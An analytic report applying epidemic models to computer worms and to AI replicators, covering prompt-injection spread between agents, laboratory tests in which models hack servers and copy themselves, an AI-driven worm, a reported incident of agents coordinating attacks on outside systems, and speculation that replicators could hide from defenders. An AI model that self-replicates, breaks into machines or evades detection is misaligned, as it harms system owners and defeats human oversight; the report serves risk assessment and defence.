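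These results concern how many machines were infected. The paper concludes that such factors also influenced cleanup, but its regression did not test decay rates, and high peaks were not associated with slow decay. Belarus had the fastest decay and a peak well above the median. Piracy therefore explains why Conficker was common in some countries better than why it lasted.

Reinfection was a serious problem inside organisations. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Comment*, Patrick Runald, who worked on several cleanups in early 2009, describes patched machines that caught the worm again through USB sticks and shared folders. Such reinfection undermines the main argument that the worm would die out, because a patch closed only one of Conficker's routes and could leave a machine susceptible to the others. The surest way to remove the worm was to switch off the whole network and clean one machine at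 a time. Runald added that firms had since largely recovered by installing patches and stopping programs from starting automatically from USB sticks. He believed that the seven million machines still infected mainly belonged to home users.

Two North American providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers caught Conficker again soon after removing it. The worm may have kept nearly all the vulnerable machines on small local networks infected while seldom reaching new networks. In that case, infections within a household or office would follow the SIS model, in which cleaned machines can be reinfected, and the worldwide total would fall whenever somebody replaced or properly cleaned all the machines in one place. The logs contain only totals by country and network, so they can't confirm this.

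**Variants that no longer scanned** explain little of the later record. The variant that the Working Group called C could not infect new machines and was installed only as an update to earlier versions. Machines with C could therefore only decline in number, which fits the record. But Conficker's makers delivered the update to only part of the botnet, during two lapses in the blocking of domains in March 2009. The 200,652 addresses that Kaspersky counted in C's peer-to-peer network were less than 4 percent of the number in the Working Group's data that July. Kaspersky's count may well be too low, but even if it were several times higher, A and B would still be in the majority, and both could still spread.

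Finally, the success of the sinkholes removed much of the reason to clean up. Joffe said that organisations had asked why they should rebuild a machine because of a worm that no longer did anything. Asghari and colleagues suspected that Internet providers, who bear the cost of helping customers, reasoned the same way. The researchers thought this was a mistake, because an infected machine is open to other attacks. Over six weeks, 15 percent of the addresses in the logs of GameoverZeus, a botnet that was still a threat, also appeared in the Conficker logs. Changing and shared addresses distort that figure, and the daily overlap was 6 percent.

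### National cleanup centres

Several governments and industry groups had set up centres that passed lists of infected addresses to internet providers and helped customers remove malware. An OECD report listed them in Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Korea and the Netherlands. Finland had run a similar system since 2005. If the centres worked, infections in these countries should have declined faster than elsewhere.

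Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker infections declined faster in countries with national anti-botnet centres. A rank test comparing decay rates in countries with and without centres gave a p-value of 0.54, so if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance more than half the time. Countries with centres had fairly low infection peaks, but so did other rich countries.

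The test included only a handful of countries with centres, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Some centres also opened after much of the work on Conficker was over. Staff at the German centre said that most of the country's response came before it opened in 2010. The researchers also checked whether the centres had left Conficker out of their efforts. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said that they had sent the Conficker data to providers, though the providers may not have acted on it.

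The Dutch figures suggest that providers could reduce infections when they acted. Retail providers had 72 percent of the country's infected machines in 2010 and 37 percent in 2013. Infections on their networks fell by a factor of more than four relative to those on other Dutch networks, while the retail share barely changed in most of the other countries with national centres. The two largest Dutch providers had been running their own cleanup programmes before the national centre existed. Because the Netherlands was picked out of 62 countries after the results were known, its figures are a reason to look at individual providers rather than evidence that the centres worked.

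### How the earlier worms survived

Conficker saved itself to disk, so it could survive for years on a machine without infecting any others. Code Red and Slammer existed only in memory, so a restart removed them. They could survive for a long time only by continually infecting machines, which is much closer to the SIS model.

Code Red also needed machines with wrong clocks to survive the dormant part of each month, but it needed very few. At the August 2001 growth rate of 0.7 per hour, with machines restarting once a day on average, each copy would infect about 17 others before a restart removed it, as long as targets were plentiful. In the simplest model, an outbreak starting from one copy would then die out early in only 6 percent of cases, and one starting from ten copies would almost never do so.

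Staniford and colleagues could not explain why the monthly returns were growing stronger in 2002. More copies with wrong clocks would not have been enough, because extra copies at the start make the peak come sooner but no higher. At a K of 0.7, even a single copy needs only about 17 hours to infect half of 160,000 vulnerable machines, and the worm had 19 days each month. The number of vulnerable machines within reach must have grown, perhaps because people were installing Windows from old discs without the patch. An SI or SIR model with a fixed population would not have predicted this growth.

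Slammer's spread didn't depend on the date, and it needed even fewer hosts. At 4,000 scans a second, one copy sends about 350 million scans a day, which gives it about an 8 percent chance of hitting any particular address. If infections last a day on average, R0 reaches 1 with just 13 vulnerable machines on the whole Internet, or about 125 if filters stop nine tenths of the packets. With so few machines the worm would eventually die out by chance, but a few hundred forgotten database servers could have kept Slammer traffic going for years. Eliminating it by patching alone would have meant fixing more than 99.9 percent of the original 75,000 machines.

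Worms on USB sticks can survive even when no infected machine is online. SoylentNews' *Ability of PlugX worm to live on presents a vexing dilemma* describes one whose makers abandoned its control address. When researchers at the security firm Sekoia took over that address, 90,000 to 100,000 IP addresses were still contacting it every day. The worm had a command to delete itself, but the researchers let national authorities decide whether to use it, because of the legal risk and because cleaning infected sticks could destroy people's files.

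French police used such a command in 2019 against a worm called Retadup and quickly cleaned more than 850,000 machines. Conficker was protected against this because it accepted only instructions its operators had signed. According to CNews' *Побежденный семь лет назад червь Retadup снова заражает устройства в России* (2026), copies of Retadup survived on USB sticks and possibly on computers without Internet access. In 2024 someone re-registered its old control domains, and between January and September 2026 Kaspersky's products blocked about 15,000 attempted attacks. A sinkhole would have recorded almost no infections after the 2019 cleanup, and an SIR model fitted to its logs would have implied that the worm was practically extinct.

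## How far the worm record carries over to AI systems that copy themselves

Code Red and Slammer were finished programs when their authors released them, and Conficker changed only when its makers issued a new version. Researchers now apply similar epidemic models to AI agents, programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks such as running commands or editing files.

The term "AI replicator" can refer to malicious instructions that pass from one agent to the next in messages or documents, while the agents stay where they are, or to an AI system that copies itself to another machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the second sense. It defines self-replication as copying, without human supervision, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its application code and the software that runs them.

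### Instructions passed between agents

An early example is *Agent Smith* (Gu and colleagues, 2024), a simulation in which one doctored image spread from one agent to over a million others and made them ignore their safety rules. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the growth as exponential. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in another experiment, Prompt Infection, the number of infected agents followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve when the agents had no central controller. As with the worms, an S-shaped curve is weak evidence for any particular model.

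*AgentWorm* (2026) uses the SIS model, in which a cleaned agent can catch the instructions again. Time runs in cycles. In each cycle an infected agent contacts k others and infects each with probability p, and operators clean a share c of the infected agents. The equivalent continuous rates are

K = ln(1 + k p)

γ = −ln(1 − c)

and infection settles at the usual SIS equilibrium.

The values of p came from laboratory tests and ranged from 0.40 for the model Kimi-K2.5 to 0.84 for Minimax-M2.5. If k = 5 and operators clean 5 percent of infected agents per cycle, R0 is between 21 and 32, and at least 95 percent of agents carry the instructions at equilibrium. If operators clean half of the infected agents per cycle, between 37 and 58 percent of agents carry the instructions at equilibrium.

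These levels are projections, and they depend on k as much as on p. When operators clean half of the infected agents per cycle, an outbreak can occur only if k p exceeds 1. With k = 1 instead of 5, the instructions would die out at every success rate in the tested range. Converting K into an hourly rate would also require knowing how long a cycle lasts.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates people who ask their personal AI assistants to read and write documents for one another. The assistants have no direct contact, so malicious instructions can spread only through the documents. In the larger simulations, the instructions reached 60 to 80 percent of assistants, through chains of up to eight hops. However, the main experiments relied on a server run by the attacker, which restored the full text of the instructions at each step. Without the server, the assistants paraphrased or dropped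 parts of the text, and the attack weakened with every hop.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models how unsafe behaviour spreads between sessions of AI models whose weights stay the same. A session can recover by itself, or an operator can quarantine or reset it. A reset session becomes susceptible again, much like a rebooted machine in the Code Red outbreak. For mixtures of AI models, the paper uses a next-generation matrix, a table of how many infections each type causes in each other type. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix is R0. The basic version of the model treats failures as independent, although sessions that share a prompt or a model version may well fail together.

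### A growth equation for AI populations

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model AI systems that gain access to computing resources and start more systems there. Let n be the number of active systems. In each interval of length τ, every system makes one attempt to add others, which succeeds with probability q and then adds κ systems on average. Over the same interval the population loses a share μ of its members. Then

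τ dn/dt = n (κq − μ).

In the notation of the worm models, K is κq/τ and the removal rate is μ/τ. The population grows exponentially if q is greater than μ/κ. Growth has no ceiling because resources never run short in the model.

Crawley and Tanaka then let the systems work together on a single attempt, so that a larger group is more likely to succeed:

p(n) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) (n/n_ref)^(−β).

Here p_ref is the success rate of a reference group of n_ref systems, and β measures how much a larger group helps. If p(n) replaces q in the growth equation, additions balance losses at

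n_crit = n_ref [(1 − p_ref) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

A population shrinks if it is smaller than n_crit and grows if it is larger, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. The worm models have no such threshold. In the SI model, a single copy can start a full epidemic. Extra copies never make each other more effective in the model, and during Slammer they slowed each other down.

In the published example, a group of 16 succeeds 10 percent of the time, growth requires 20 percent, and β is 0.035. The threshold for growth is then about 463 systems. Halving β would raise the threshold to about 13,400, and doubling β would lower it to 86. Measuring β accurately enough would be hard because, at 0.035, doubling the group from 16 to 32 raises the success rate only from 10 to 12.2 percent, and reliably detecting that difference would take roughly 3,000 attempts at each size.

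Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy theory and do not claim that current systems are near a threshold. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published data on security-related tasks only cover groups of up to 16 agents.

### Laboratory tests of self-replication

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families covering four parts of self-replication: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing a copy on new hardware and keeping it running there. They concluded that none of the models they tested was yet a credible threat, though all were improving quickly. The models did well at obtaining computing resources but struggled to install copies and keep access to them. AISI cautioned that a model could pass every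 component task and still be unable to replicate from start to finish.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the whole sequence at Palisade Research, a safety research group. The researchers told each model to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of an AI model there. The percentages below exclude runs in which the model refused.

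| Model | Gained full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

The two Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. In one test, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from one machine to three more, on three continents, in 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers had prepared all the targets and supplied their addresses.

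In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues released an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 machines. They gave the machines various common weaknesses, and the worm had to work out an attack for each one. In 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 percent, and reached about five generations.

Anthropic published a study of smaller models in October 2026. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials, while smaller models completed individual steps but not the full sequence. Anthropic expects small models to catch up by the end of 2026. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the test software had launched the models, told them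 to spread and left the target machines open. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* also describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed.

### Why a success rate is not K

For an AI replicator, K is the product of three quantities:

K = (attempts per copy per day) × (share of attempts aimed at a suitable machine) × (share of those that produce a copy able to continue).

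Component tests measure only parts of the last factor. Opus 4 gained control of the server in every run but produced a working copy in only 6 percent. A model that completes each of five independent steps 80 percent of the time completes all five only 33 percent of the time. Scores also depend on how many tries a model gets. Air and colleagues mention that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families, but a task counted as passed if one of ten tries succeeded. A model that succeeds on 6.7 percent of tries has a 50 percent chance of passing under that rule.

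Given time, a system can also achieve more than a low success rate suggests. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, multiplied the success rates for the three stages of Guan and colleagues' worm and calculated that a full attack would succeed about 37 percent of the time. The worm still reached 62 percent of the machines, presumably because it could try again.

The new copy must also be as capable as its parent. Opus 4.6 succeeded 81 percent of the time, but this result doesn't meet the condition because it was installing Qwen3.5-122B-A10B rather than itself. Any further spread would have depended on Qwen, whose success rate was 19 percent on the first target, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third group of targets.

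Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines is probably the main bottleneck in practice, but they didn't test that step, so their timings give an upper limit on growth rather than an estimate. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy made another every hour without fail, one copy would become 4,096 in 12 hours. With a new copy every half hour, it would become 16.8 million. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* mentions a public simulator, which also shows a worst case.

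The experiment by Guan and colleagues suggests slower growth. Going from one machine to about 21 in a week means an average growth rate of 0.44 per day, or one doubling every 38 hours. The rate was probably higher at first, because the network had only 33 machines and new targets soon became scarce. Anthropic expects the number of copies to double every few days according to Nolan, but roughly every day according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. Over 30 days, doubling daily turns one copy into about a billion, while doubling every three days gives about a thousand.

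There appears to be no growth curve from an outbreak in the wild for either kind of AI replicator. Crawley and Tanaka wrote in October 2026 that nobody had observed a takeoff. In May, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly knew of no malware in the wild that copied itself along with its own language model, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

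The nearest real event is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents used an internal message board to coordinate attacks on outside systems, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Crawley and Tanaka would count recruiting an agent that is already running as growth. But OpenAI had started these agents, so their number isn't evidence of how fast an AI system could take over machines.

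### The assumptions one by one

Assuming a fixed number of vulnerable machines was reasonable for Slammer's first minutes and roughly right for Code Red's first day. The assumption failed over months, as Code Red's monthly returns grew stronger and Conficker's hosts slowly disappeared. For an AI replicator, the number could change within days. The worm built by Guan and colleagues used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Each new flaw could make patched machines vulnerable again, so the SIR model's permanently immune group might not exist.

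Hardware limits N as well. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two high-end graphics processors (GPUs), which few Internet-facing servers have. Smaller models can run on a wider range of hardware. Anthropic split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, though it ran slowly. If every copy needed 15 boxes, a million vulnerable boxes could run at most about 67,000 copies, so a modeller would have to count possible copies rather than vulnerable devices.

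The assumption of **a constant attempt rate** held fairly well for Code Red but failed for Slammer within three minutes because of network congestion. AI systems that copy themselves could hit a similar limit much earlier. The larger Qwen model is about 295 million times the size of Slammer's packet, and sending it takes at least 16 minutes over a gigabit connection, or 2.6 hours at 100 megabits a second. Copies can avoid that transfer by downloading the weights from a public site, as some did in Palisade's tests, but the site's owner can then block them.

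Guan and colleagues' worm avoided the hardware problem differently, by having infected machines without a GPU send their queries to infected machines that had one. As with the shared connections in the Slammer models, once those GPUs were busy, infecting more machines without GPUs would not add attempts.

**Random contact** was an accurate assumption for Code Red and Slammer, but not for Conficker, which also searched nearby addresses. It is a poor assumption for both malicious instructions and AI systems that copy themselves. The instructions spread through working relationships, because people share documents with colleagues rather than strangers. A self-copying system could look for machines with suitable hardware, or use what it finds on one machine to reach the next. Modelling either kind of spread would require a table of rates between groups, as it would for Conficker.

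Identical copies of a worm still behaved differently because the machines they ran on differed, which is probably why Witty lasted longer than its fitted curve predicted. With AI replicators, the copies themselves can also differ. Malicious instructions tend to degrade as agents paraphrase them, which lowers K from one generation to the next. Notes left by earlier copies can raise K. In Anthropic's tests, a small model's success rate at the setup task rose from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent when later copies could read such notes. If nothing else changed, that would nearly double K.

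Even the worms did not always have the **fixed code** that the models assume. Someone changed 13 bytes of Code Red and turned a slow worm into a fast one. Between such changes, an analyst could read the program and learn how it picked targets and when it would stop. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* mentions an accidental kill switch that halted the WannaCry worm after seven hours in 2017.

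An AI replicator can write new code as it spreads. Digital Trends reports that in Anthropic's study, a small model got itself running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. An analyst would learn very little about what the system will do next from reading its weights.

**Slow human response** was the most reliable of these assumptions in the worm record. Nobody could respond in the ten minutes Slammer took to spread, and the median decline in Conficker infections was under 1 percent a week. Air and colleagues contrast the 30 to 60 minutes per replication with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion. But the 10 days covers all kinds of attack, and O'Reilly thinks that moving 100 gigabytes across a company network at every hop would be very conspicuous. Owners of GPU servers also have a financial reason to notice when someone else uses them. TV boxes may be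 more like the neglected computers on which Conficker survived.

Defenders can use AI too. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports that after the July attack, Hugging Face patched its security using GLM-5.2, the same model that completed Anthropic's replication test. Guan and colleagues suggest turning their worm into a tool that finds and repairs weaknesses. In the equations, such a tool would raise the removal rate and reduce N, perhaps within hours rather than months. Nobody has measured whether AI would speed up attackers or defenders more.

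### A worked example with small errors

Suppose that an AI replicator starts with 10 copies and spreads according to the SI model. None of the following inputs is a measurement:

- There are 100,000 suitable machines, each able to run one copy.
- K is 0.25 per day, so the number of copies doubles every 2.8 days at first.
- The copies search at random, so K is proportional to both N and the attempt rate.

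Suppose the modeller's estimates of N and the attempt rate are both off by 25 percent in the same direction. The last column uses the SIS model, with defenders removing 15 percent of copies per day but leaving the machines vulnerable.

| Case | N | K per day | Copies after 30 days, no removal | Copies after 30 days, with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 25% lower | 75,000 | 0.14 | 670 | 8 |
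| Central | 100,000 | 0.25 | 15,300 | 200 |
| Both 25% higher | 125,000 | 0.39 | 113,000 | 11,600 |

Without removal, the highest result is about 170 times the lowest. With removal, it is about 1,500 times the lowest, and only some of the three cases still produce an epidemic. In the lowest case, K is just below the removal rate, so the replicator slowly dies out.

If N is correct and only the attempt rate is wrong, the forecast ranges from 2,700 to 54,000 copies without removal. Assuming errors of only 25 percent is also optimistic. Before Code Red, the obvious estimate of N was eight times too high, even though people could count web servers. Nobody has a comparable count of machines that an AI system could both break into and run on.

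### Uses that don't require a forecast

The argument for keeping the models is that some of their results hold even when the estimate of K is badly wrong. Suppose defenders can either halve the number of vulnerable machines or halve the time each copy survives. Both measures halve R0. For a replicator that searches at random, halving the number of targets changes the early growth rate from K − γ to K/2 − γ, while halving survival time changes it to K − 2γ. The first rate is half the second for any K and γ that leave both rates positive, so a modeller can rank the two measures without knowing either value.

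Removal thresholds and growth ceilings are useful in the same way. With a K of 0.25 per day, defenders would have to remove each copy within four days on average to stop the spread. If each copy needs an hour to make another, and makes one at a time, the number of copies can at most double each hour, however well the system chooses its targets.

The opposing argument is that an AI replicator could react to the defence, which would make K and γ depend on each other. If a system made half as many attempts and so went unnoticed for four times as long, K would halve but R0 would double. Someone watching only the growth rate would think the outbreak was coming under control. Patching might also achieve less than the equation predicts if the system could switch to a different weakness.

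*Adaptive agentic worms are here*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that a swarm of agents could evolve by trying different prompts and tools without changing its weights. Crawley and Tanaka's threshold would cause a different kind of failure, because a system could show no growth in tests on a small group but still grow in a larger group.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. Laboratory tests support the claim that replicators can adapt, both to unfamiliar machines and through inherited notes, and the July incident showed that agents can coordinate outside a test. There is much less evidence that a replicator would deliberately hide or wait. Guan and colleagues left concealment out of their worm on purpose. According to Air and colleagues, AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5 to 60 percent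 between 2023 and 2025.

The people who release an AI system could tell it to hide, so it wouldn't have to develop that aim itself. Anyone using these models to compare defences should therefore repeat the comparison with a slower, harder-to-detect replicator to see whether the same defence still performs best.
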